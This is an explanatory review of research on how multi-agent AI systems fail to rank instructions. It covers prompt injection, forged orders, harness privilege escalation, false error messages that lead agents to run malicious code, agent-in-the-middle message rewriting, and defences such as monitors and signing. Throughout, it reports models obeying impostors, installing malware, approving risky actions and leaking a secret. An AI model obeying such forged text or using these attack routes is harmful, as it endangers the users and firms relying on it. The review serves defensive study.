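*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) helps to separate mistaken identity from deference. It divides compliance with a ranking of sources into identifying the instructions in a context, working out which of them prevail, and producing a response that follows only those. When a model mistakes a speaker's identity, it ranks the instruction wrongly because it assigns it to the wrong source. Training the model to respect the ranking can't fully correct this, since the model may apply the rule faithfully to the wrong speaker. With deference,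 the model may get both the speaker and the ranking right and still do what the lower-ranked speaker wants.

Mistaken identity is the best-supported explanation for why models follow commands hidden in web pages and other tool output, but it doesn't explain every failure. In an experiment cited by Gupta and Tembey, Dong and colleagues examined 634 Qwen3-8B turns that contained an injection and in which a probe had detected the model's exposure to it. In 47% of these turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. The Varonis email agent failed in a similar way when it sent out credentials despite an instruction to verify identities first.

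Models can also follow instructions they judge to be wrong even without impersonation. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) gave five coding models incorrect diagnoses of software faults. When asked directly, the models usually recognised that the diagnosis was wrong, but they made more errors when told to follow it than when they worked out the problem alone.

Claims of rank can have a similar effect. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), compliance with a rule collapsed across the tested models after a manager claimed to authorise an exemption. Real managers often can grant exemptions, so the models did not necessarily misjudge who was speaking, or make a mistake at all. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites earlier work in which models responded more to social signals of authority and expertise than to the formal markers of priority.

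Having no way to check a message matters most where the software has already accepted a false identity as genuine, as at ServiceNow, and it may have contributed to Ash's mistake too. But this explains the trivia results poorly, because the models could check the note against their own knowledge and had answered correctly a moment earlier. They may have deferred to the note because they assumed a verified source knew better, which is often a sensible assumption.

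Records of real incidents can't show which explanation applies. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) notes that a single incident doesn't establish how a model represented each source. Researchers would have to reconstruct the situation and run it many times, changing one thing at a time. For Ash, they could add the owner's user ID to the context and change nothing else. If Ash then refused the stranger, the missing information would explain much of the original failure.

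If Ash still obeyed, researchers could ask it to name the sender and give its evidence. An answer of "Chris" would suggest mistaken identity, while "someone using Chris's name" would suggest deference or excessive helpfulness. The question might prompt the model to check who sent the message, so researchers would need to ask it in separate runs and also use a probe that compares messages from the real owner and from strangers. It would help to isolate deference if they changed the sender's claimed rank but kept the sender's known identity fixed. If a sender already identified as an outsider got more cooperation by mentioning a senior title, confusion about who was speaking couldn't explain the difference.

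### How far the results apply to messages from other agents

None of the probe or trivia experiments used live messages between agents, and the five roles covered by the probes don't include another agent. How well the results apply to such messages therefore depends partly on how the harness tags them. A subagent's report often returns to the orchestrator as tool output. If the report contains a command forged to look like the user's, the command's style conflicts with its tag, which is the same conflict Ye and colleagues studied.

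If the receiving harness tags A2A requests as user messages, genuine and forged requests arrive with the same tag and may be written in the same style. The model could identify the role correctly and still obey an impostor, because the "user" tag doesn't specify which user or agent sent the message.

In the probes, text in the style of a model's own answers scored 85–98% as the model's answer, even inside tool tags. The test used answers that the same model had generated. This result may matter more for agents than for web pages, because an orchestrator reading a report from a subagent on the same model might represent the report partly as its own earlier output, and examine it less closely than one from a different model. That last step is speculation, since the paper doesn't test attacks written in this style.

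The authority-bias results apply most directly to reports. A subagent may write that it has checked a figure against an official record, and the orchestrator may have no practical way to repeat the check. In the refund example, the finance director's approval is also a claim of fact, so an agent that ignored every command in outside text could still accept it. Kumar and Chopra warn that a model can refuse the instructions in a document and still believe its description of the task. They did not test whether a changed answer leads to a changed action. A wrong trivia answer does no harm, so a model might be more careful before it moves money. But the Varonis agent sent credentials to an outsider, which is a reason not to rely on such caution.

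## Whether instruction-hierarchy training covers messages from other agents

Since 2024, developers have trained models to rank the sources of their instructions. This training ought to protect orchestrators against forged orders much better than it protects subagents. An orchestrator should treat a subagent's report as information, so a command hidden in the report carries no authority. But a subagent is supposed to obey its orchestrator, so the training favours obeying a forged order that appears where the orchestrator's orders normally do.

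### How models learn the ranking

Wallace and colleagues proposed instruction-hierarchy training in 2024, according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The method ranks each message by its role, typically with the system above the user and the user above tool output, and trains the model to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict.

Each training example of this kind needs a conflict and a known correct outcome. For example, the system message might forbid a shopping assistant to disclose customers' addresses, while a web page the assistant opens contains an instruction to send one to a stranger. The developer rewards outputs that follow the system message and ignore the page's instruction. After many such examples, the model should apply the same ranking to conflicts it has never seen. Some examples must contain no conflict,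 because an assistant that ignored everything on web pages would be useless.

Ordinary training may strengthen the same habit. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that models learn largely from conversations divided into roles, in which the assistant nearly always follows the system and the user. A model could learn to associate those roles with obedience even from data that nobody designed to teach this.

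The ranking depends on a small set of role tags. Zhang and colleagues note that everyone who shares a tag gets the same rank, so the administrators, moderators and ordinary members of a group chat may all count as "the user". *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* uses four ranks (system, user, conversation history and tool). None is meant for another agent, so an agent's message has to take a rank designed for something else. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules relevant to which rank that should be.

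### Claude's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave. Anthropic published this version in January 2026 and uses the document in training, but warns that a model's behaviour may not always match it.

Claude has three types of principal: Anthropic, operators (who build products on the model), and users (who talk to it). Trust generally declines in that order, but users have some entitlements that operators can't override. Whether a party is an operator or a user depends on its role in the conversation, so an AI agent can be either.

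When a Claude orchestrator sends instructions to Claude subagents, it acts as their operator, their user or both. It should treat the output they return like a document or a search result. If that output contains instructions, the orchestrator should take note of them but need not obey them.

An agent that represents somebody else isn't necessarily a principal. If Claude negotiates for one person against another person's agent, it should be courteous to that agent but doesn't have to follow its instructions. Claude may treat the agent with suspicion if it shows ill intent.

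These rules don't settle the refund example. The shop's orchestrator sends requests to the payments agent much as a user would, but it represents the shop, not the payments firm. The payments firm could clarify the orchestrator's role in its system prompt, such as by telling its agent to treat the shop as a user who may request refunds of up to $50. Where roles remain unclear, Claude has to use its own judgment. Anthropic expects to publish more detailed guidance on systems with several agents.

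The constitution deals directly with some false claims of identity. Claude should assume by default that it isn't talking with Anthropic, and should be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from the company. If text in a user's turn claims to come from the operator, Claude should be wary of giving it more trust than it would give a user.

Askell and colleagues relax this rule for requests that would make Claude more cautious. If text supposedly from the operator asks Claude not to swear, Claude can comply, because it would do the same for a user. This makes sense for swearing but is riskier for agents that control something valuable. The impostor who wrote to Doug and Mira asked them to stop listening to the "fake Andy", which sounds like a request for more caution. If they had complied, their real owner would have lost control of them. A forged order to suspend all refunds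 could also seem cautious while harming the shop and its customers.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as a reorganisation around five values. The revision also updates the chain of command, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as the framework for deciding which instructions apply.

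Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new guidance also covers context from tools. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, although individual rules may have changed.

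In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) defines five levels of authority: root rules that no message can override, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then guidelines. Tool output, the model's own earlier messages and quoted or untrusted text have no authority, so a model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an exception to that exclusion. The same version lets a model treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority in some cases, when doing so fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

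The 2025 list of roles doesn't include other agents, so an agent's message has the authority of whichever role the harness assigns it. OpenAI defines the user role broadly enough to include other data supplied to the model as well as what people type. Plain instructions in that role have a user's authority even if no person wrote them.

A developer could avoid this by marking another agent's message as untrusted text and giving it limited authority. For example, the payments firm might tell its agent to carry out the shop's refund requests up to $50. The agent would then refuse the $80 request, but it would still accept a forged request for $40.

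The 2025 rules also cover delegated work. A model that uses subagents must make sure they keep to the scope agreed with the user, such as limits on spending and tools, and respect orders to stop. Only the original user or developer may approve a wider scope. But a subagent that hears only from its orchestrator may be unable to find out what the original user approved.

If the origin of an instruction is unclear, the model should ask the user before taking any action that could have serious consequences. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, where an attacker has added orders to switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The model should question these orders.

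The model can catch that attack because the orders look wrong, but it would have no such clue with an ordinary-looking refund request. Asking for confirmation helps only if the question reaches someone other than the impostor. If the harness has put the orchestrator in the user's slot, a subagent's question may go back to the source of the forged order. The ServiceNow attacker approved the creation of a new administrator in much the same way.

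OpenAI's multi-agent service, which is still in beta, labels messages between agents more explicitly. According to OpenAI's documentation, a root agent can create subagents, which can create their own. Each message starts with a short header giving its type, the recipient's task name and the sender. Any agent can receive ordinary messages and final answers, but only subagents can receive new tasks. The service explains this format to the agents in a developer message that the application's own developer can't edit or remove.

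OpenAI's software delivers these messages, so the sender's name in the header should be more reliable than one that an agent writes for itself. But the header identifies only the last sender. If a subagent copies a command from a malicious web page into its final answer, the header will correctly name the subagent but won't show that the command came from the page.

The documentation doesn't assign these messages a rank in the chain of command. It says all the agents are equally capable and have the same tools, so the message type is the clearest sign of which messages an agent should obey. A subagent that receives a "new task" has good reason to carry it out, wherever the content originally came from.

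### When the harness raises an attacker's rank

A harness can put an attacker's text in the orchestrator's slot without the attacker having to break into it. He et al. demonstrated this in six harnesses for coding agents. When an orchestrator delegates a task, the harness gives it to the subagent as a user message, although no user wrote it. If the orchestrator took the task from a malicious file, the subagent receives the attacker's instruction with the rank of a user message instead of tool output.

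He et al. call this instruction privilege escalation. They rank system prompts and similar text highest, then user messages, then tool output. Escalation happens when the harness, while building the context for a step, gives a piece of content a higher rank than it had when it first entered the agent system. The model receives the new rank but no record of the original one.

This differs from the role confusion that Ye and colleagues studied because the text here has a real user tag, so even a model that reads tags perfectly will give it a user's authority.

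One test used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. An attacker controlled the repository the agent was working on and left instructions there to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the machine. This was clear from the server's code. When the instructions asked the agent to start the server itself, it inspected the server, recognised the danger and refused. When they asked it to delegate the job, it did so, and its subagent, which saw the request as a user's message, started the server.

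He et al. attribute the different outcomes to the change of role, but the two versions also differed in other ways. The subagent started with a fresh context and said it would run the script directly, whereas the main agent had inspected the server before refusing. The subagent might also have refused if it had inspected the server first. A cleaner test would give two fresh subagents the same task, one as a user message and the other as tool output.

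A second test added automatic permission review, in which a separate model check decides whether the user authorized each risky action. This time, the delegated message included a statement that its author knew the risks. The reviewer correctly rated the action as high risk but allowed it on the grounds that "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The effect of the wrong role is easier to see here because the reviewer cited the user's supposed approval.

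The full evaluation covered 13 attack objectives, including stealing data, tampering with files, disrupting the system and running code remotely. With unrestricted permissions, the attacks achieved every objective on all six harnesses. With automatic review, they did so on all three harnesses that offered it. Once the attacker's text had reached the user rank, the attacks succeeded 97.3% of the time on average. That figure excludes attempts in which the text never reached that rank, so it doesn't measure how often an orchestrator agrees to delegate a malicious task.

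The orchestrator already violates the instruction hierarchy when it agrees to delegate, because the request came from a file with no authority. The mistake is easy to make because delegating looks harmless and is part of an orchestrator's normal work.

Some harnesses also let an agent define custom subagents, each with its own system prompt. If the attacker's text gets into that prompt, it gains the top rank and applies whenever the subagent runs. These attacks succeeded in 80.3% of attempts on average. He et al. raised text to user rank in two further ways, through long-running goals and scheduled tasks. In both, the harness stores a piece of text and later presents it to the model as a new user message.

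A harness could prevent all this by giving a delegated task the lowest rank of any source that contributed to it. But orchestrators routinely build tasks from files, web pages and tool results, so a strict version of this rule would leave many legitimate tasks with no authority, and the subagent would have no reason to carry them out. To avoid this, the harness would need to separate the user's request from the material the orchestrator added, which is difficult once the orchestrator has rewritten both in its own words.

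### How reliably models follow a visible ranking

Correct ranks help only if the model applies them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models do, using a system that allows many more ranks than the usual role tags. The harness attaches a number to each instruction, and the prompt begins with a rule for which numbers take priority. A payments firm could use this to rank its own orchestrator above a customer's agent, and both above a web page.

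The benchmark has 853 tasks, about half of them in coding, with up to 12 ranks in a single task. In a typical coding task, the model must write a working program while following 12 style instructions, many of which conflict. For example, one might require two-space indents and another four-space indents, and the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

In tests in spring 2026, the best models passed fewer than half the tasks, and frontier models such as GPT-5.4 passed about 40%. Results worsened as the number of ranks increased. Changing only how the prompt expressed the ranks lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%.

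The strict scoring may make these results look worse than they are. A coding task counted as passed only if the program worked and satisfied every prevailing style instruction, and there were six of these on average. A model that got each of six instructions right 86% of the time, independently, would satisfy all six only about 40% of the time (0.86⁶ ≈ 0.40). The tasks contained no deception, since each instruction carried its true rank. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model tracks a complicated ranking, a skill it would need before it could resist an impostor in a large team of agents.

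In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally broke the hierarchy more often when more conversation separated a system instruction from a conflicting user request. The tests placed zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two. In tasks about the form of an answer, such as its length or use of capitals, Gemma and Qwen failed more often to recall the system instruction in their reasoning as the gap grew. A coding or research agent may run for far more than eight turns, so its owner's rules can end up far behind the latest message.

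In most of its failures on the security tasks, by contrast, Claude reached the right decision in its reasoning but didn't follow it in its answer. In one example, a model noted that it must not reveal a secret access code, then revealed the code while rewriting its system instructions as pseudocode. The analysis relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect how they reached their answers.

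Models were much better at detecting a conflict when that was their only task. In a separate test, the system prompt told Gemma to answer only in English, and a later message asked for French. Gemma answered in English 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. When asked separately whether the messages conflicted, it was almost always right.

The researchers built two monitors on this result, neither of which needs extra training. The first runs a second copy of the model alongside the main one to look for conflicts in the incoming messages. If it finds one, it discards the main model's draft, inserts a warning and starts again. The second waits for a complete draft, checks it against the higher-ranking instructions and has the model correct any violation. This takes longer but can also catch cases where sound reasoning led to a bad answer.

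Across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3, the better monitor reduced failures to follow the rules by 81% to 99%. For GPT-5.3, the reduction was 86% against fixed attacks but only 45% against attacks that adapted to the defence. The monitors also depend on the ranks they are given, so if a harness has already labelled an attacker's task as the user's, a monitor will detect no conflict unless the task breaks a system rule.

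### What the training is worth against impostors

Hierarchy training is easy to adopt because it needs no new protocol, key exchange or cooperation from the firms whose agents send the messages. It also seems to stop many simple attacks when the harness tags them correctly. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against agents that use tools, Gemma-4-31B obeyed the attacker in only 3.69% of cases, and in none with a monitor. Codex also refused the request involving the dangerous server when that request arrived as tool output. Neither result isolates the effect of the training. Codex, for example, could have refused simply because the server was dangerous.

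The ranking can also limit the damage from a successful impersonation. If the payments firm puts a $50 limit in its system prompt, the limit applies to anyone in the user's slot, including an impostor, so the model doesn't need to know who is asking. Similarly, a system rule against opening the machine to outsiders would outrank the order to start the server even after that order had gained user rank. The long-context tests show that the model may not follow such rules every time, so a rule in the system prompt is a weaker safeguard than a limit enforced by the payment software.

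But the training doesn't let the model check who wrote the message in a slot. The stranger's private messages to Ash presumably arrived in the same slot that the real Chris would have used, so ranking that slot above tool output couldn't have helped Ash tell the stranger from Chris.

Better training could even help an attacker who has already gained a higher rank. It makes a model less willing to obey tool output and more likely to obey its user consistently, and a subagent in one of He and colleagues' harnesses would see the attacker as the user. Developers can reduce this risk by training subagents to question dangerous orders of any rank. That would help with a server that exposes the whole machine, but not with a forged $40 refund, because the only thing wrong with the refund is that the shop never asked for it.

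## False errors and orders that redirect a group of agents

An orchestrator can ignore every command in a subagent's report, but it still has to act on the facts in it. If a subagent reports that a file won't open until someone runs a repair script, running the script looks like the obvious next step. An attacker who can plant a false error message can therefore redirect a group of agents without openly giving any of them an order. Unlike the delegated tasks in He and colleagues' tests, a false error travels up to the orchestrator and works without any change of rank.

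### From a false error to running code

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) demonstrated the attack in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. They tested systems built with AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, open-source frameworks for assembling groups of agents. Such a group might have an orchestrator, a subagent that reads files or web pages, and another that writes and runs code.

The user asks for something harmless, such as a summary of a file, and the orchestrator gives the job to the file reader. The attacker has written the file to look like an error message or administrative notice. According to the file, the real content is unavailable until someone runs a certain piece of code.

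The file reader can't run code, so it reports what it found, including the supposed fix, to the orchestrator. The orchestrator hasn't seen the file, so it relies on this report and asks the code subagent to fix the problem. The code subagent then runs the attacker's program, which can take over the user's device or steal data from the environment where the agents work.

With GPT-4o as the model, the attack succeeded between 58% and 90% of the time, depending on the orchestrator. Since the model stayed the same, much of the spread probably comes from how each orchestrator plans and assigns work. Triedman and colleagues compared these rates with those of two simpler attacks: putting a plain malicious instruction in the content and asking for the harmful action directly. The false error could succeed even when the individual agents resisted both. A few months later, the security company Trail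 of Bits (2025) released working demonstrations in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*.

A false error can concern a payment as well as code. *VIGIL* (2026), which proposes a defence against malicious tool output, treats fabricated errors as a separate class of attack. In its example, an agent tries to read a file and gets a notice that payments are running in batches, so the system can't accept the user's exact amount. The notice supplies a different recipient and a fixed sum. In the refund case, a customer could attach a "receipt" containing a notice that refunds to the original card are failing and must go to another account. A subagent that summarised the receipt accurately would pass the false notice to the shop's orchestrator.

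### Why the group fails when its members refuse

Triedman and colleagues found that a group of agents could run malicious code even though its members refused the same request alone. To recognise the attack, an agent would need information about where the code came from, what it does and what the user wanted. The file reader can identify where the code came from, but nobody has asked it to do anything dangerous. The orchestrator has the user's request for a summary but only a second-hand description of the file. The code subagent has the code, but may not have been told that the user asked for a summary or that a stranger wrote the fix.

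This gets worse when the orchestrator retries. Its job includes working around failures, and it may treat a refusal as one more failure. Suppose the code subagent refuses a malicious request 80% of the time and the orchestrator tries three times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Real attempts aren't independent, and the orchestrator may reword its request after each refusal, which could make the code look more legitimate.

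An honest agent can also relay a lie told by its own principal. The 2026 paper *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* describes tests in which agents arranged meetings for students. The models refused to deceive another agent when directly asked to, but if a student presented false information as fact, the student's agent passed it on. The false information was meant to convince the other agent that a commitment on its own student's calendar had been cancelled. The message came from a genuine sender that did not intend to lie, so neither authentication nor honesty training would have stopped it.

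### Commands from a fellow agent

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether a model that refuses a dangerous command from a person or a document will carry it out for another agent. They tried to get 18 models from 2024 and 2025 to install malware by putting the command in a user's message, in hidden text inside a document, or in a message from another agent. In the third case, one agent read the poisoned document but had no tool for running commands, so it had to pass the command to a second agent that had one.

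Of the 18 models, 17 ran the malware when the command came from a user, 15 when it was in the document, and all 18 when another agent sent it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B refused only the command in the document, while Llama 4 refused both that command and the user's.

These counts treat a model as vulnerable if the attack worked even once in up to 18 attempts (six prompts, each run at most three times), so they don't measure how often the attack worked. The most effective prompt for the document route worked 78% of the time, and the most effective one for the agent route worked every time.

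Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat fellow agents as inherently trustworthy, but their comparison changed more than the sender. The attacker's prompts contained odd spelling, urgent demands and orders to ignore what the model knew, all of which might arouse suspicion. The first agent passed on only the command, so the second never saw those features. In addition, the second agent's only job was to run what the first one sent. A fairer test would give the second agent the same bare command from a human user.

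Another of their experiments is evidence against the idea that models generally trust fellow agents. They gave three of the models a tool meant only for testing network connections. The attacks through the user and the document still worked, because the models passed the tool a network address with the malicious command attached. In the two-agent system, the second agent picked out the address and dropped the rest, so the attack failed. The two-agent attack worked again when the tool was a file-search program that could also start other programs. The receiving agent's capabilities and its understanding of its task mattered at least as much as who made the request.

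### A false administrator in the user's request

Attackers can also claim authority in the request that gives a group its task. *TAMAS*, a benchmark by Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025, later in the ACL 2026 proceedings), covers six kinds of attack on groups of four agents working in education, law, finance, healthcare or news. For the impersonation attack, the researchers added a phrase to the user's request that attributed a harmful action to someone senior, such as an administrator. The attack succeeded if an agent called the tool for that action.

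Each of ten models faced 50 impersonation attempts in each of three AutoGen set-ups. The average success rate was 78% with a central orchestrator, 80% when the agents took turns in a fixed order, and 82% when each agent chose who went next. Individual results ranged from 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to 98% for GPT-4o-mini, both with fixed turns. With the central orchestrator, no model refused any request outright, although four sometimes stopped partway through.

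Kavathekar and colleagues attribute these results to the priority agents give to apparent authorities. The benchmark can't confirm this because it has no condition that removes only the false authority. Many of the agents might have obeyed without it. In one case, an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as possibly malicious and then deleted them.

The attack also tests trust in the user's request more than trust between agents, since the false claim is present from the start. The researchers did try having one agent use persuasive language to influence the others, but this failed with every model in every set-up. A false error in another agent's report may succeed where persuasion fails because it gives the orchestrator a practical problem to solve rather than an argument to resist. The two studies used different tasks, though, so comparing them doesn't test this explanation.

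### What newer models do

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so we can't assume the success rates apply to current systems. More recently, *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested a milder form of the same problem, in which a subagent reads a forged record and passes on its false content. It didn't repeat the attack that ran malicious code.

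They used Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each had to answer questions about invented events using a folder of documents that held a forged record beside the genuine one. A careful reader could spot the forgery because it was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had. One version of the forgery was a note signed with the title of a senior archivist, claiming that others had misread the record. Another combined this note with a false correction and several more documents that repeated the error.

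The orchestrators were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. In some runs they read the files themselves, and in others they had to rely on a subagent. The weaker subagents were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-terra. The table shows how many of 180 questions each system got wrong because of the forgery.

| System and forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Weaker subagent reads them | Equally strong subagent reads them |
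|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, combined forgeries | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation did almost no harm when the subagent was as capable as the orchestrator. It became dangerous when the orchestrator relied on a less careful subagent to read the evidence. Companies have good reason to use this arrangement because smaller models cost less.

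Claude Code's records of the combined attack show that an orchestrator that opened the files itself noticed the forgery's missing origin every time, while the weaker subagent mentioned it in only 96 of 180 reports. The orchestrator gave the false answer 64% of the time when the subagent's report lacked this warning. It still did so 22% of the time when the report included the warning, so it was partly at fault. When the attack used only the archivist's note, the error rates were 13% without the warning and 7% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

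Wang and Mannby also found that models' acceptance of a forged report depended on how it arrived. Models accepted the same report in 102 of 120 cases when it came as a subagent's result and in 18 of 39 when it came as a peer's message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 always rejected the peer's message, yet accepted identical content from a subagent. Models may trust an answer they requested more than one that another agent volunteers, which would help explain why false errors work so well on orchestrators.

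Some findings are encouraging. The tested systems resisted forged documents that contained an explicit instruction to the reader. The attack also failed in a code repository, where an agent could check a claim with a single search. The researchers forced the orchestrators to delegate, but in normal use an orchestrator could open a doubtful file itself.

A strong model can still accept a forgery when it reads the files alone. Codex's orchestrator accepted a forged correction notice in 172 of 180 cases. Claude Code's orchestrator accepted that notice less often, but did so in 175 of 180 cases after the researchers removed its two telltale flaws.

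These results suggest that current models have become much better at rejecting text that looks like an attack, but have improved less at doubting text that looks like information. A false error is somewhere in between, because it looks like information but leads to an action. A request to run unknown code should also raise more suspicion than a question about an archive. The 58–90% range is therefore probably too high for today's best models, but Codex delegated the dangerous server job in He and colleagues' test, so the risk remains.

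### Checking reports and limiting what they can trigger

The simplest defence is to show the orchestrator more of the original evidence. In a further test by Wang and Mannby, a system gave the false answer in 15 of 40 runs, but in only 3 when the subagent had to quote the original record. A warning that the files might be unreliable reduced the errors to 1, and having the orchestrator read the record itself reduced them to 0. There were too few runs to rank the three methods reliably. All of them have drawbacks, since an orchestrator that rereads everything gains little from delegating, and one that distrusts every report may reject good ones.

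Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested defences in the software around the models. They built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents and tried 14 kinds of attack on it, with 50 prompts for each. They used three older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and recorded the worst result for each attack. Four defences together reduced the attacks' average success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

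One of these was to sign every message between agents and attach a record of where its content came from. Attacks through those messages fell from 31% to 2.8%, but attacks through documents and other tool output stayed at 43%. Signing wouldn't stop a false error either, since the file reader's report would carry a valid signature. The record of origin may also have contributed more than the signature to the drop in message attacks. In one of the attacks, a compromised agent puts instructions into its own output, which it could presumably sign like any other message.

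Another defence used software outside the model to limit each agent to the tools for its role. This stops a deceived file reader from running code. It wouldn't have stopped Triedman and colleagues' attack by itself, because the file reader in that attack never ran anything, and the orchestrator instead asked a subagent that was allowed to run code.

Paul and Nandy also filtered messages for instructions and mapped which agents should normally contact each other. A monitoring agent flagged departures from that map and caught 84% of the attacks that relied on manipulating the orchestrator. The attack prompts were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to the defences might succeed more often. A model that checks whether each step serves the user's goal can also be misled by the same false error as the orchestrator, because fixing an error appears to serve that goal.

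A harness can avoid relying on that judgment by fixing the permitted steps before any agent reads outside material. For a request to summarise a file, it could allow the orchestrator to call only the file reader. The false error would still reach the orchestrator, but the harness would block the call to the code subagent. Some genuine errors need code to resolve them, and the harness would then have to ask the user.

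A map of permitted steps works less well against the false receipt. Reading a receipt and then sending a refund is a normal sequence, so the map would allow the payment. The shop would also need a rule about the payment's details, such as allowing refunds only to the card in its own order database.

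## Interception and rewriting of messages between agents

A false error works only if an honest agent reads it and passes it on. An attacker between two agents doesn't need this help, because it can change the agents' own messages directly. In the refund example, the attacker could change the amount in the shop's request and forward the rest unaltered.

### Taking over one agent's incoming messages

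He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, call intercepting and rewriting messages between agents an agent-in-the-middle attack, after the man-in-the-middle attack on ordinary networks. Their attacker can read and replace the messages that reach one agent, the victim, but it controls no agent and has no access to the other agents, their tools or the messages on any other link. It knows the group's task, but not how the agents are connected or which models they use.

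A fixed false message would soon stop fitting the conversation, so the attacker has a language model write new ones. Each time a message for the victim comes in, the model reads it along with its last instruction and the attacker's goal, assesses how much progress that instruction made, and writes the next one based on that. The victim's reply then carries the attack to agents the attacker can't reach directly.

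The researchers built groups of three to six agents with AutoGen and Camel, another open-source framework. By default, the agents and the attacker ran on GPT-4o. The groups answered multiple-choice questions in biology and physics and solved short programming problems. In some tests, the attacker tried to get a specific result, either an answer shifted four letters along the alphabet or a program with an extra function that listed the files in users' folders. In others, it tried to make the whole group refuse the task.

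The experiments connected the agents in four ways. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a tree, agents at the bottom discuss the question and report to parent agents, which decide the answer. In a complete structure, every agent can message every other agent, and in a random structure, the connections change with each task. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in AutoGen.

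| Structure | Shifted answer (biology) | Added function (HumanEval programming problems) | Refusal (biology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Tree | 40.7% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Complete | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| Random | 51.5% | 82.6% | 89.2% |

The success rate was at least 40% across both frameworks and all tasks. The extra function was easily accepted because the program still solved the problem. A shifted answer is easier to notice, since "F" isn't an option when the choices run from A to D.

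### Structure, position and claimed rank

In the chain, the victim was the second of three agents, so its work went directly to the agent that submitted the answer. In the complete structure, other agents could challenge a strange answer. In the tree, the victim was at the bottom, and the attacker had no control over the discussion above it. Attacking a parent in the tree instead raised the success rate for shifted biology answers from 40.7% to 67.4%. In the complete structure, attacking the third speaker instead of the second raised the rate from 43.9% to 95.3%, probably because fewer replies followed.

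The ranking of structures is less certain. The groups differed in size and in who gave the final answer, and a later replication found a different order. Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, rebuilt the attack from its published description and ran it on Gemma-4-31B. On multiple-choice questions in AutoGen, the chain was the least exposed structure (20.1%) and the complete structure the most exposed (83.7%). In Camel the chain was the most exposed, as in the original study, at 89.8% compared with 1.4% for the tree. Designers therefore can't count on a particular structure for protection. The replication does confirm that newer models are vulnerable, since the attack succeeded every time on programming problems in AutoGen, whatever the structure.

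The attack also relied on false authority. The attacking model posed as the platform's product manager announcing a mandatory update in the strongest version, and as a security-conscious colleague in the weakest. In the AutoGen tree, the attack's success rate on biology questions rose from 19.5% with the weakest version to 40.7% with the strongest. The stronger prompts also had better arguments and a firmer tone, so the test doesn't show how much the title itself contributed.

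He, Lin and colleagues then attacked two existing systems whose agents play the staff of a software company. In MetaGPT, the attack succeeded at least 75% of the time against each of the four roles they targeted. In ChatDev, it succeeded in 45% to 69% of cases against the chief technology officer and the programmer, but never against the chief executive or the chief product officer.

ChatDev fixes the topic and expected output of each phase, which left no room for the attacker's function in the early planning phases. This restriction probably mattered, though another possible reason is that those two roles don't write code. MetaGPT's product manager doesn't write code either, and attacking it worked at least 90% of the time. A group that has to debate freely couldn't use this restriction.

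### Small changes over many turns

A monitor can easily notice messages from a supposed product manager. In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make smaller changes and spread them over a conversation. Their attacker controls some of the links between agents and can watch the system for a long time. In each round, the model either picks an agent and a change that brings the attacker's goal a little closer, or leaves the messages alone.

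To train the attacking model, the researchers had a search program try different sequences of changes on a simulated group of agents. A second model estimated how far each change would push the group off course. This produced about 20,000 pairs of a better and a worse change per training round, and the training made the attacking model more likely to choose the better one. The attacking model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters.

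When the model alters a message, the new text must stay close in meaning to the original. Software turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and scores their similarity, with 1 meaning no measurable difference. The subject, verb and object must score at least 0.80 on average, and the whole message must score more than 0.92.

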